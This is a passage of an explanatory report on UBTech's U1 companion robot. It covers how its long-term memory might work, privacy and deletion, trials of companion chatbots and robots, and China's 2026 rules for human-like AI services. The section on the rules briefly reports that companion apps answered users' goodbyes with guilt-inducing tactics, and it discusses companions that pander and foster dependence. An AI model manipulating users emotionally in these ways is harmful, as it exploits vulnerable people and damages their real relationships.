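UBTech promises that the U1 will get to know its owner over years. Agent Memory OS is meant to keep a record of the user for as long as the robot lasts, and Cheng reports that the fast and slow brains together should track the user's emotions over a long relationship. UBTech says the robot also carries over memories first formed in the UWORLD phone app. 李佳 (2026) calls the emotional model 养成系 in *机器人女友来了！优必选重磅首发，最高售价99万元*. The term comes from games in which the player raises a character, so owners should expect to shape the robot by living with it.

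No customer has had time to check any of this. 杨 mentions reports, which the company denied, that the U1 Pro would be delayed until 30 November. Even if the first robots shipped on schedule in mid-September, by early December no customer's robot could have had more than about eleven weeks of memories from the home, or five months counting the app.

### Why a language model does not remember

Training sets a language model's parameters, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The model writes each reply from the text in its prompt. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because the software sends the earlier messages again with every new one. If the software starts the next morning with a prompt that leaves out those messages, the model has no information about the day before.

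The simplest way for the robot to remember someone would be to keep every word and put all of it into the prompt, but it would then take too long to reply. The text would be easy to store, since an owner and a robot who exchange 5,000 words a day produce roughly 10 megabytes a year, less than a few photographs. But a year of text is also about 2.4 million tokens. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 40 minutes to read them at 200 TOPS.

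The software could instead train the model further on each owner's conversations. This is slow, can damage the model's other abilities, and makes it hard to find a single fact among billions of parameters to correct or delete it. Most published systems therefore keep memories in a separate database and copy a few into the prompt when they seem useful. UBTech has not described its design, but its promise that users can view and delete their data would be much easier to keep with a database.

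Two published robot systems suggest what else such a memory might hold. *ABot-AgentOS* keeps several kinds of signal in a lifelong memory and splits processing between the robot and the cloud, and *RoboMemory* includes a memory for places. Their developers tested them on physical tasks such as navigation. RoboMemory's average success rate was 25 percent above that of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but this is little evidence of whether a robot can keep track of a family's good and bad times.

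### One memory from July to October

Suppose a U1's owner says on 4 July, "My sister's in hospital and they don't know what it is yet."

The software first has to choose what to keep. It might use a language model to pick out facts that could matter later. The model might leave out a remark that the owner's sister hates lilies, even though it would be useful when the owner wants to send her flowers. The software has to decide before the owner's later questions are known, and it usually can't recover what it discards.

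It then stores the fact with a date. "Yesterday" and "next week" become useless within days unless the software converts them into calendar dates. It also helps to separate the time when something was true from the time when the robot learned it. Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Zep*, a memory system for chatbots. In the example, the records might look like this by October:

| Record | Robot learned it | True from | True until | Basis |
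|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister is ill | 4 July | Early July | Late September | Owner's words |
| Sister has recovered | 11 October | Late September | | Owner's words |
| Owner is sad about sister | 4 July | 4 July | Unknown | Robot's guess from the voice |

Next comes retrieval. An encoder converts each record and the owner's latest sentence into numbers, and the software looks for the records whose numbers are closest. Closeness of meaning is often not enough. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues built simulated characters who lived in a small virtual town, and ranked each character's memories by

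score = recency + importance + relevance

A language model rated each memory's importance, and the recency score fell by half a percent for every hour since the character had last used the memory. After three months the recency score for the sister's illness would be nearly zero, so the robot would retrieve the record only because it is important and fits the subject. That seems about right for a serious illness. It would work less well for the name of the owner's new colleague, which is unimportant by most standards but awkward to forget.

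On 11 October, the owner says, "She ran five kilometres on Sunday." The owner never says "my sister has recovered", so to update the record the software has to infer that "she" is the sister, that someone seriously ill is unlikely to run five kilometres, and that the new fact replaces the old one. If the software only adds the new sentence to the database, both facts remain, and a later mention of a hospital may retrieve only the older one. The robot would then ask whether the sister is any better, months after she went back to running.

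Overwriting the July record would also be a mistake. The owner might say in December, "It's been a hard year," and the illness would be part of the reason. A good system would keep the old fact and mark it as past.

Finally, the software has to forget some things, because a crowded database makes it harder to find the right record. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, gave a companion chatbot a forgetting curve borrowed from psychology:

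R = e^(−t/S)

R is how well the chatbot retains a memory, t is the time since it last recalled that memory, and S is the memory's strength, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each recall. With t in days, retention after a week is 0.1 percent for a memory the chatbot has never recalled and 25 percent for one with a strength of 5. This simple rule uses how often people talk about something as a measure of how much it matters to them. If someone found it too painful to mention a dead parent, their companion would gradually forget the parent.

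People often try out a chatbot by joking or playing a character. If the robot receives those conversations from the phone app and stores them as facts, some of its first memories of its owner may be false. UBTech does not say whether owners can review the app's memories before the robot receives them.

### When the robot stores a wrong emotion

The last row of the table is the least reliable because it rests on the robot's guess. The owner may have sounded flat on 4 July because of a cold. A wrong guess would lead to only one badly judged reply if it weren't stored, but once recorded it can affect the conversation whenever the sister comes up. The robot lowers its voice, the owner responds in a more subdued way, and the robot treats this as further evidence of sadness.

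The emotion records a robot saves can also be much less accurate than its emotion readings overall. The invented U1 that was 90.8 percent accurate got 75 of 150 emotional moments right and wrongly detected an emotion in 17 neutral ones. Suppose it saves a record only when it detects an emotion. If it mistook the other 75 emotional moments for neutral, it would save 92 records, 82 percent of them correct. If it instead detected the wrong emotion in all 75, it would save 167 records, only 45 percent of them correct.

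Correct memories can also distort a robot's judgement. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), Fang, Xu and colleagues gave 15 language models standard tests of emotional understanding, with different descriptions of the user in memory. The right answers didn't depend on the user, but the models interpreted the scenarios differently depending on the description. Several strong models were more accurate for socially advantaged users. The tests used written scenarios, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a robot that also hears a voice.

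When the software labels someone's mood, it could also store what it observed ("spoke quietly, short answers"), mark the label as a guess, and let the label expire within days, since moods pass sooner than illnesses. It could also check with the person by asking, "You sounded low when you talked about your sister. Was I right?" Asking once would be reasonable, though it would be tiresome every evening.

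### How well tested systems remember

The best-known test is *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which has 500 questions about long chat histories. The shorter version gives a model about 115,000 tokens of past conversation per question, equivalent to only about 17 days with a U1 at 5,000 words a day. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 87 percent of the questions correctly when given only the relevant conversations, but 61 percent when given the whole history, so a model can miss information even when it is in the prompt.

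Rasmussen and colleagues compared Zep with the same model reading the full history. The example questions here are invented to match the sister's illness.

| What the question tests | Example | Full history | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the user said | Which hospital was she in? | 81% | 93% |
| Something the assistant said | What did you suggest I bring her? | 95% | 80% |
| A preference | What should I do this evening? | 20% | 57% |
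| Facts from several conversations | How many times did I visit her? | 44% | 58% |
| Time | How long was she ill? | 45% | 62% |
| A changed fact | How is she now? | 78% | 83% |
| All questions | | 60% | 71% |

The changed fact was easier than one might expect, probably because the history states the change fairly clearly. Counting and reasoning about time were harder. Zep did worse than the full history at recalling what the assistant had said, presumably because it saves facts about the user more carefully than the assistant's remarks. A companion robot with this weakness could remember the sister's scan but forget that it had promised to ask about it.

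Zep also cut the response time from about 29 seconds to under 3, still far longer than the half second UBTech advertises for the fast brain. *Mem0* (Chhikara et al., 2025) describes a quicker system that typically found its memories in 0.15 seconds and finished its answer in 0.7. A U1 could plausibly greet its owner at once and mention the sister a moment later.

Scores on LongMemEval have risen quickly since. *Hindsight* (Latimer and colleagues, 2025) keeps facts about the world, the assistant's own experiences and its opinions in separate stores. It raised the score of an open model with 20 billion parameters from 39 to 83.6 percent, and reached 91.4 percent with a larger model. In early 2026 the software company Mastra reported about 95 percent for a system that condenses the conversation into a dated log and keeps all of it in the prompt. Remembering a few weeks of conversation is no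 longer a serious obstacle, and the smaller model's result suggests that it doesn't require a very large model in the cloud.

The older *LoCoMo* (Maharana and colleagues, 2024) uses invented conversations between two people over as many as 35 sessions. These are short enough by current standards for a model to read in full, and in Chhikara and colleagues' comparison, a model that did so scored 73 percent, while Mem0 scored 67. Scores also depend on who runs the test. Chhikara and colleagues gave Zep 66 percent, while Zep's developers got 75 for the same product after correcting an earlier figure of 84.

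AI systems still do poorly on harder memory tests. For *MemoryAgentBench* (2025), Hu, Wang and McAuley gave systems long lists of facts in which later entries contradicted earlier ones. When a question required combining several updated facts, every system scored in single digits. A companion robot would often face such questions. If a user's sister has recovered and has also moved to Chengdu, the answer to "Can she come on Sunday?" depends on both changes. In *PersonaMem* (2025), Jiang and colleagues had leading models choose the reply that best suited a user whose tastes and circumstances had changed over as many as 60 sessions. The models were right only about half the time. *HaluMem* (2025) found that systems invent or garble facts while saving and updating them, then repeat the mistakes in their answers.

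*ES-MemEval* (2026) comes closest to the U1's purpose because it tests memory in emotional support over many sessions. Users in its conversations reveal things in fragments, often indirectly, and their state keeps changing. Retrieving past conversations made the models' statements more factually consistent, but the models still had trouble tracking the order of events and how a user's condition had changed. UBTech says its memory will track these things, so a score on such a test would be more informative than one on LongMemEval.

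None of these tests runs for years with a real person. They also consist mostly of direct questions, whereas a companion has to judge when to bring something up without being asked. For example, a robot could answer every question about the sister correctly and still mention her illness at her birthday party.

### Where the record is kept

In its press release, UBTECH says that users own their data and describes three layers of protection: local-first processing, minimal cloud dependency and hardware safeguards that the user controls. The company says it encrypts data when the robot does need the cloud. eWeek adds that sensitive memories stay encrypted on the device.

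Encryption protects the data on a stolen robot or in an intercepted message. It offers less protection from whoever runs the cloud model, since a server normally has to decrypt the owner's words before the model can process them. To get an answer from the cloud model, the robot may also have to send stored memories, such as the sister's illness. The phone app is a clearer case of memories held outside the robot, because they existed before the owner had a robot to store them on.

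It would help to know whose servers these are. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）* (2026), by the lawyers 陈, 原 and 李 of the Chinese firm Han Kun, notes that several companies are usually involved in one robot. The lawyers recommend finding out who decides what the data is for, who can update or stop the system remotely, and who holds the evidence needed to reconstruct what the robot did. UBTech calls the U1's software fully proprietary, which suggests that few companies are involved, but it has not named them.

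The U1 does not seem to have a public privacy policy yet. The closest guide is UBTech's *AI Wukong Robot Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers a much smaller and cheaper robot. That robot saves voice chats as long-term or short-term memory, uses Alibaba's Qwen language model, and sends speech to Alibaba's cloud. UBTech keeps the data it collects on servers in mainland China, though face data stays on the robot. The U1's policy may well be stricter, given the robot's price and the promises made about it, but the Wukong policy shows what the company considers acceptable for a talking robot with a memory. Mozilla Foundation's *Ubtech Jimu Robot Kits* criticizes how long it took to find the privacy policy for an older UBTech product's app.

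The hardware safeguards could be the strongest of the three layers. A switch that cuts power to the microphone works even if the software has a fault. The press release gives no details of the safeguards, and they conflict with the robot's main attraction, because a U1 with its microphone off can't detect that its owner sounds tired.

### Training, recommendations and deletion

UBTech says it does not train its models on the data stored locally. Jiao Jichao told 罗 that training on simulated people cuts off the risk of a privacy leak at the source. This removes one risk, but the robot still has to record its real owner to work, and those recordings could leak no matter what UBTech trained the model on. UBTech's statement about local data also does not rule out training on conversations sent to the cloud. In its *AI LINKY Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers another talking device, UBTech reserves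 the right to use personal data to improve its services and develop new features.

A company can use a robot's memories to sell things as well as to train models. According to 李佳, James Zhou said at the launch that the robot would know which sports star he likes and what meat he likes to eat, and would recommend many services to him. If the robot has stored that its owner's sister is ill, it could recommend a florist or health insurance. UBTech says that users own their data, but that leaves open whether the company may use a memory to sell them something, or whether a shop could pay to have the robot recommend it.

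Cheng reports that users can view, export and delete their data at any time. How much control this gives them depends on whether that data includes only what they said, such as "My sister's in hospital", or also the robot's conclusions, such as the label "sad", the importance score and a summary like "worries about her family". Those conclusions influence the robot's replies more directly than the original recording does, so an owner who can see only the transcripts would not find out why the robot keeps lowering its voice.

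Deletion has the same difficulty. If the owner deletes the sentence from July but the software keeps the summary it wrote in August, the robot still has the information. Under the Wukong policy, UBTech also may not be able to remove data from backups immediately after a request, though it promises to isolate the data until it can.

The list of rights omits correction, which may be the most useful right when a memory contains guesses. An owner whose robot still has the sister recorded as ill after she recovers would rather fix that entry than delete everything about her. The Wukong policy allows corrections through customer service, and UBTech gives itself up to 40 days to respond. Telling the robot would be quicker, if the update step works.

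Exporting the record is useful only if another system can read the file. Almost any future companion could use a list of dated sentences, but not a list of encoder outputs, because another encoder arranges its numbers differently. UBTech doesn't let outside developers modify the U1, so owners can't install a memory system of their choice.

### Visitors and the people an owner talks about

The sister's illness is on file even though she never bought a robot or agreed to anything. When she visits in October, the U1 may record her face and voice as well, since it listens without the wake word that a smart speaker requires. The rights to view, export and delete belong to users, so she doesn't have them.

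The robot may also reveal one person's conversations to another. If it can't tell two voices apart, it could ask the sister about the owner's bad week, or tell the owner what the sister said while the owner was out of the room. UBTech admits in the Wukong policy that the robot cannot keep different users' conversations separate, and it warns people to be careful what they say in company. The policy also makes the account owner responsible for helping others see or delete their data. That arrangement can work between sisters who get along, but it works much less well for a cleaner, a lodger or a partner who is about to leave.

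A U1 could store nothing about people it doesn't recognise, but it would still have to analyse every face at least briefly to identify strangers. It would also miss a good part of its owner's life if it ignored everything about visitors. A visible light while the robot is recording and a guest mode that saves nothing would be reasonable compromises, but UBTech has announced neither.

UBTech plans to give away 100 replicas of particular people, each with a "dedicated long-term memory system". The company does not say whether that memory starts empty or contains material about the person the replica imitates, or who may delete it if relatives disagree.

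### Repair, resale and the end of the service

A memory that exists only on the robot is private but easy to lose. If the main circuit board fails after three years, a replacement may look the same but have no record of its owner. A backup would prevent this, but it creates a second copy that somebody has to store and protect. If the robot goes to a workshop with its memory intact, the owner needs to know whether a technician can read that memory. UBTech had not published full after-sales terms at launch, according to 新浪网's *优必选·优世界U1机器人伴侣官方正品 11.98万起售后为何成核心风险？* (2026).

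Resale should be simpler. If the robot encrypts everything with one key, destroying that key immediately makes the whole record unreadable. The seller would still have to delete any data held by the app and the cloud, and remove the robot from the account. Owners who die or move into care can't do this themselves, and their heirs may be left with a robot that holds more information about the owner's last years than they have.

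UBTech also might not last as long as an owner's relationship with the robot. It is growing fast but still loses money. Under its Wukong policy, whoever takes over the data after a merger or bankruptcy must follow the existing policy or ask users for consent again. That protects the data to some extent, but it doesn't keep the robot running. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its companion robot for children, would stop working because its conversations depended on the company's servers. Embodied later released software that let technically skilled owners run a substitute server at home. A U1 without its slow brain might still blink, turn its head, say a few phrases and hold years of memories, but have no model large enough to make much use of them.

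## Does long-term use help or harm people, and what do the rules require?

It is too early to say whether living with a U1 helps or harms people, because UBTech delivered the first robots only in September 2026, to businesses. The best evidence comes from chatbot trials lasting a few weeks and from studies of much simpler robots. These suggest that a companion can relieve loneliness in the short term, that the heaviest users may become dependent, and that many owners will probably lose interest. China has had rules for this kind of product since July 2026, and they almost certainly apply to a U1 in a private home there.

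### Deliveries and first users

Deliveries began on 16 September as planned, according to *交付缩水八成，优必选给具身智能泼了一盆冷水* (齐, 2026). The first customers were two Chinese car dealer groups, Yongda and Boshi (波士), and a robot theme park in South Korea. These business deliveries may explain why UBTech and its JD store contradicted each other in late September about whether deliveries had begun. UBTech also told 杨 that it was shipping robots in the order customers booked them. But Boshi signed its agreement on 15 July, six weeks after pre-orders opened on JD, so UBTech presumably has a separate queue for businesses.

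UBTech has not published how many robots it has delivered. At the launch it hoped to fill all 13,361 orders by the end of the year, but 齐 reports that in late August its finance chief expected to deliver only 1,500 to 2,000, or 11 to 15 percent. On 11 November Yongda, a car dealer, ordered 400 U1 Pros for delivery this year, which would be at least a fifth of the expected deliveries. Yongda plans to use them for product demonstrations, sales promotion and customer service, according to 金融界's *优必选与永达汽车签约 400台U1 Pro订单金额超6500万元* (2026). 中财网's *优必选首获消费级大单 渠道跑通但交付成关键胜负手* (2026) cites analysts who doubt that UBTech can deliver on time, because too much of the silicone skin fails inspection and the supply of custom motors is still unreliable.

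Two days before the Yongda order, UBTech and a subsidiary of China Telecom set a target of 100,000 robots within three years. The target is not an order, and it includes wheeled robots. 21世纪经济报道's *优必选发力仿生机器人，三天两签渠道大单* (2026) reports that UBTech vice-president Jiao Jichao has said humanoids need at least another eight to ten years to enter homes.

Press coverage up to early December seems to contain no private owner's account of living with a U1, and no figures on how people use the phone app. The closest to an owner's account is an interview with a prospective buyer in 谢 (2026), *优必选超仿生机器人亮相，预售订单破万台 你会买个“赛博伴侣”回家吗*. She is 40, lives alone in Hangzhou and plays romance games. She paid the deposit because the promotional videos looked lifelike, but wanted to reconsider after seeing the price.

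We won't learn much about companionship from the showroom robots either, because a visitor who chats with one for five minutes while waiting for a test drive has no time to become attached to it or bored with it.

### A few weeks with a chatbot

In the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, and asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reports that participants were slightly less lonely at the end but socialised less with other people. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial can't show that the chatbot caused either change.

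The people who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Heavy use might be harmful, or lonely people might talk to chatbots more. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not assign the amount of use. They did assign people to use voice or text. Compared with text, voice at first seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. This is a reason for caution about a robot whose owner is supposed to talk to it every day for years.

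Two other trials had better comparisons for judging benefits. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had some people talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day while others played word games. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. They report that people became most attached to a moderately eager version, but a month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

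*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking with another person, and better than watching videos. This seems to conflict with the results above, but the paper mainly compared how people felt just before and just after a session. Both findings can be true, because a robot could cheer its owner up every evening for a year without making the owner any less lonely in general.

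How helpful a companion robot appears depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) asked new university students to exchange messages every day with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student, or to write a short journal entry. Messaging a fellow student reduced loneliness, but messaging the chatbot did no better than writing in the journal. A university can easily introduce two students to each other, but a housebound widower's realistic alternative to a robot may be watching television.

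### Robots over weeks and months

Social robots have existed longer than good chatbots, so some studies of them cover longer periods. Many are about Paro, a furry robot seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke it. *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (Robinson et al., 2013) found that care home residents who spent time with Paro became less lonely than residents who continued with their usual activities.

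*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), a larger trial by Moyle and colleagues, compared residents with dementia who received a working Paro, the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or usual care. The working robot improved mood and agitation more than usual care did, but it was better than the switched-off seal only at holding residents' attention. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having something soft to hold and somebody to bring it.

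Pepper, the humanoid that SoftBank advertised as able to read emotions, is more like the U1. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022) programmed it to adapt its conversation to the culture of care home residents in England and Japan. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* found that residents' emotional well-being improved compared with usual care, but found no clear effect on loneliness.

A robot's manner can also affect how much it helps people. In *A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-being* (2023), Jeong and colleagues compared three versions of a small table-top robot. Two offered the same well-being exercises, one acting as a coach and the other as a supportive companion. The companion built the most trust and improved well-being the most, which gives some support to UBTech's approach.

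| Study | Participants | Length | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other ways of using the same chatbot | Heavier users lonelier and more dependent |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant social effect |
| Kirk and colleagues | 3,532 adults in all trials | Up to a month | More and less relationship-seeking versions | Attachment without a benefit to well-being |
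| Li and colleagues | About 300 students | 2 weeks | A fellow student or a journal | Only the fellow student reduced loneliness |
| Robinson and colleagues | 40 care home residents | 12 weeks | Usual activities | Less loneliness with Paro |
| Moyle and colleagues | 415 people with dementia | 10 weeks | Switched-off Paro or usual care | Working Paro better than switched-off Paro only for engagement |
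| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 33 care home residents | 2 weeks | Usual care | Better emotional well-being, no clear effect on loneliness |
| Jeong and colleagues | 70 adults | 8 weeks | Two other versions of the robot | Companion version most effective |

None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether people would still want the robot after a year. *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017) reports on a six-month study that placed 70 robots in homes and asked people why they stopped using them. It concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use at first, but that people keep using it only if it is useful to them.

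This is a problem for UBTech, because the U1 does no housework and conversation is its only real function. But the robots in that study could not hold a proper conversation. A U1 with a good language model and a working memory should stay interesting for longer, although nobody has tested how much longer.

Having to recharge a robot can also wear down its owner's interest. Fernaeus and colleagues (2010) followed six families who had Pleo, a robot dinosaur, for two to ten months. *How do you play with a robotic toy animal?* describes how the families' enthusiasm faded and how having to keep recharging the toy got in the way of play.

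### What a short battery life changes

TechNode reports complaints that the U1's battery, which runs for two to four hours on a charge, would not last the night. *优必选发布仿生陪伴机器人 称很可能进入乙游赛道* (杜知航, 2026) gives over four hours for the Pro. An engineer who builds robots told 谢 that it was too early to talk of all-day companionship with such a battery, and that the casing tends to get hot while charging.

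The robot's short battery life probably won't prevent excessive use. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, and even a two-hour charge allows 24 times as much conversation. When the battery runs out, the owner can continue in the phone app. Because average use in the trial was so low, it provides little evidence about owners who talk to the robot every evening until it needs charging.

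Battery life is a more serious limitation for safety. Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026) quotes a Chinese social media user who would gladly buy a U1 if it reminded her to take her medicine and called the emergency services when she fell ill. A robot that runs for four hours a day is off for the other twenty, unless it also works while plugged in. An alarm button would better protect an older person who lives alone.

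The robot's body could strengthen or weaken the effects found in the chatbot trials. A life-size figure that makes eye contact and feels warm may be easier to become attached to than text on a screen. But people can carry a phone with them, and a U1 Pro cannot walk and weighs up to 42 kilograms, so it stays where its owner put it. The people who buy one will also differ from the paid volunteers in a trial, and some may expect a lot from it.

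### Companionship or compliance

Michael Tam, who runs UWORLD, told 刁 that human–robot companionship was "an entirely new solution" for mental health. UBTech lists psychological healing and companionship for older people among the U1's uses. The studies above do not justify Tam's claim. They offer somewhat more support for UBTech's, since the clearest benefits were in care homes, where staff brought the robots and often stayed during the sessions.

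The main philosophical criticism is of companions that never object. Bai Huiren, who teaches philosophy at Zhejiang University, told 顾 that if people form close relationships with such robots on a large scale, they could easily come to see compliance as the ideal of intimacy. They might then lose the ability to deal with differences and conflict in real relationships. Bai argues that people also grow through arguments and misunderstandings, unpleasant as they are.

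UBTech's founder, James Zhou, has more or less advertised the quality that worries Bai. According to 谢, he said the robot "won't say 'you're so annoying'" and will keep its owner company in whatever they want to play. A Weibo user quoted by Global Times made a similar point to Bai's, contrasting an "endlessly gentle and compliant" robot with people's urge to leave a real relationship at the first sign of friction.

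Bai's prediction is plausible but largely untested. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant damage to people's relationships over three weeks, but that is far too short for someone to lose the ability to argue. Heavy ChatGPT users are less sociable, which fits the prediction but may have other causes. UBTech could also build a companion that sometimes disagrees or encourages its owner to ring a friend, but it may not want to sell one, since its customers may be paying to avoid that.

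Bai also questions whether a companion needs to look human, since pets and plants can provide stable emotional support. The evidence for Paro, a robot seal, is better than for any humanoid.

UBTech denies marketing the U1 as a romantic partner and, TechNode reports, says the Chinese authorities support emotional companionship as a direction for the industry. But on launch day, according to 杜知航, the company said it might well enter the market for otome games, in which a mostly female audience pursues romances with fictional men. The male U1 wears a black suit and gold-rimmed glasses, and the company restricts both models to adults. UBTech may be sincere about its marketing, but it has given buyers good reason to expect a romance.

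### The ethics committee

At the launch, UBTech announced an ethics committee to review its AI and robotics work and to assess and monitor the risks. The company had begun publicly recruiting outside advisers only a week earlier. 顾 calls the committee hasty and suggests that by creating it, UBTech tacitly admitted that the product raised ethical problems.

UBTech would probably have needed such a committee even if nobody had criticised the U1. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that separate Chinese rules from spring 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set one up. Some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs expert review.

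Any review the committee has done of the U1 came only after thousands of people had ordered one. The committee's value will depend on whether it can stop or change a product that the company wants to sell.

### Replicas of particular people

Ulanoff rejects UBTech's plan to give away 100 replicas and calls the U1 "an imperfect combo of cool and creepy". This is more a gut reaction than an argument, but many people would share it.

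*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024) presents a more detailed case, chatbots that imitate the dead. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska argue that both the person imitated and the future user should have a say, that only adults should use such services, and that users need a dignified way to end them. A dignified ending would be harder with a U1 than with an app, because a family that no longer wanted the replica would have to decide what to do with a life-size body that has a dead relative's face.

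The replicas could comfort some people, and the effect may depend on whether the person being replicated is dead or working in another city. None of the trials above tested a replica of someone the user knew. At most, the evidence shows that people can become attached to a chatbot within weeks, even when it resembles nobody in particular.

It is also unclear how UBTech will make them. Staff at its JD store told 顾 that the robot's structure and face moulds limit buyers to customising the hair, clothes and make-up for now. UBTech would presumably have to make 100 new faces individually, which is feasible for a donation but expensive for a product.

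### What China's rules require

Five Chinese government departments published the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa (2026), a Japanese law firm, translates all 32 articles in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*. Earlier Chinese AI rules dealt mainly with data and individual pieces of content. *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (陈姿含, 2026) explains that this was not enough for companions because each message can be acceptable while all of them together amount to emotional manipulation.

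The rules on dependence are the most extensive. A provider may not pander to users so much that it induces dependence and damages their real relationships, manipulate them emotionally into unreasonable decisions, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. It must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, and remind them prominently if they show signs of becoming too dependent.

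Article 18 also requires that every user get a reminder about the time after each two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins list this duty as applying to users who show signs of dependence, but the article's wording does not limit it to them. A U1 with a two-hour battery might run out of power when the reminder is due. It is also unclear what counts as continuous use for a robot that sits in the living room and listens without a wake word.

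When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with tactics such as making them feel guilty for leaving. A regulator can test for such tactics fairly easily, but it is much harder to decide when a kind robot has become too accommodating. 张颖 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, asks how companies are supposed to implement the bans on pandering and induced dependence.

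If a provider finds that a user is in extreme distress, the service must respond with calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The provider collects these contact details at registration.

UBTech's accuracy claim matters for this duty because a company that advertises such a figure can hardly argue afterwards that it had no means of noticing an owner's despair. Recognition errors could also lead the robot to alarm a relative needlessly. If the robot handles most conversations locally, as UBTech promises, its software has to detect the danger itself or send the company enough data for somebody else to detect it.

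For older users, the provider has to give guidance on healthy use, display the risks prominently and respond quickly to questions and requests for help. The draft of December 2025 would have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives, but the final text dropped the ban, so UBTech may give an elderly widow a replica of her husband.

Article 14 bans virtual relatives and virtual partners for anyone under 18, so UBTech may not give a child a replica of a parent. Its plan to support children who grow up apart from their parents seems to conflict with this ban as well as with the company's own adults-only rule. A replica that belonged to the grandparents might be permitted, but somebody would have to keep the child from using it as a substitute parent.

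The provider must encrypt or otherwise protect users' conversations, let users copy and delete them, and share them only with clear consent or where the law allows it. Some of UBTech's privacy promises are therefore legal obligations. The provider also needs separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information. The rules don't specify whether emotional data counts as sensitive. Chinese privacy law lists biometric and health information as sensitive, so a recording used to identify a face would normally qualify, but it is less certain that the label "sad" in a memory file would.

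If no other law sets a penalty, the highest fine for breaking the rules is 200,000 yuan, less than a quarter of the price of the cheaper U1 Ultra. It applies only if somebody's life or health has been harmed. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would cost UBTech far more than the fine.

### Do the rules cover the U1?

The rules apply to AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. They list text, images, sound and video as examples. They do not mention robots, but the list is open-ended, and nothing in the text excludes a service because it has a body. UBTech advertises the U1 as a robot with a persona for long-term companionship, which closely matches the services the rules describe. The phone app falls under the rules for the same reason.

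Chinese legal experts treat companion robots as covered by the rules. In *“机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), 法治日报 bases its questions about the rules on a full-size bionic robot with more than 13,000 orders, which is plainly the U1. The law professor 张力 applies the rules to such robots but says they are a new kind of combined product that still needs more detailed standards and liability rules. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) places physical safety under a separate system of standards for humanoid robots.

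张力 also thinks advertisers should not promise to "cure loneliness" or replace family affection, because nobody can prove such claims. Tam's description of an "entirely new solution" for mental health comes close to such a promise. Under Article 31, UBTech also has to follow the health authorities' rules if it sells the U1 for psychological healing.

The rules exempt customer service that involves no continuing emotional interaction, so a U1 that greets visitors and explains cars at Yongda's dealerships may fall outside them. The same model would be covered once somebody took it home. With Boshi offering rentals, it could also become unclear whether UBTech or the dealer is the provider responsible for a customer in distress. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for not defining clearly enough who is responsible, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers.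 They would also consider users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection, whereas the rules go mainly by age. A depressed 35-year-old who lives alone might be at greater risk from a U1 than a cheerful 75-year-old.

A provider has to assess a service's safety when it launches and submit a report to the provincial internet regulator. UBTech opened its app to users two weeks before the rules took effect but delivered the first robots two months after they did. The report should cover how the company identifies users in crisis and how long people use the service, which is much of what a buyer would like to know, but the rules don't require anyone to publish the report.

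### Sales in the European Union

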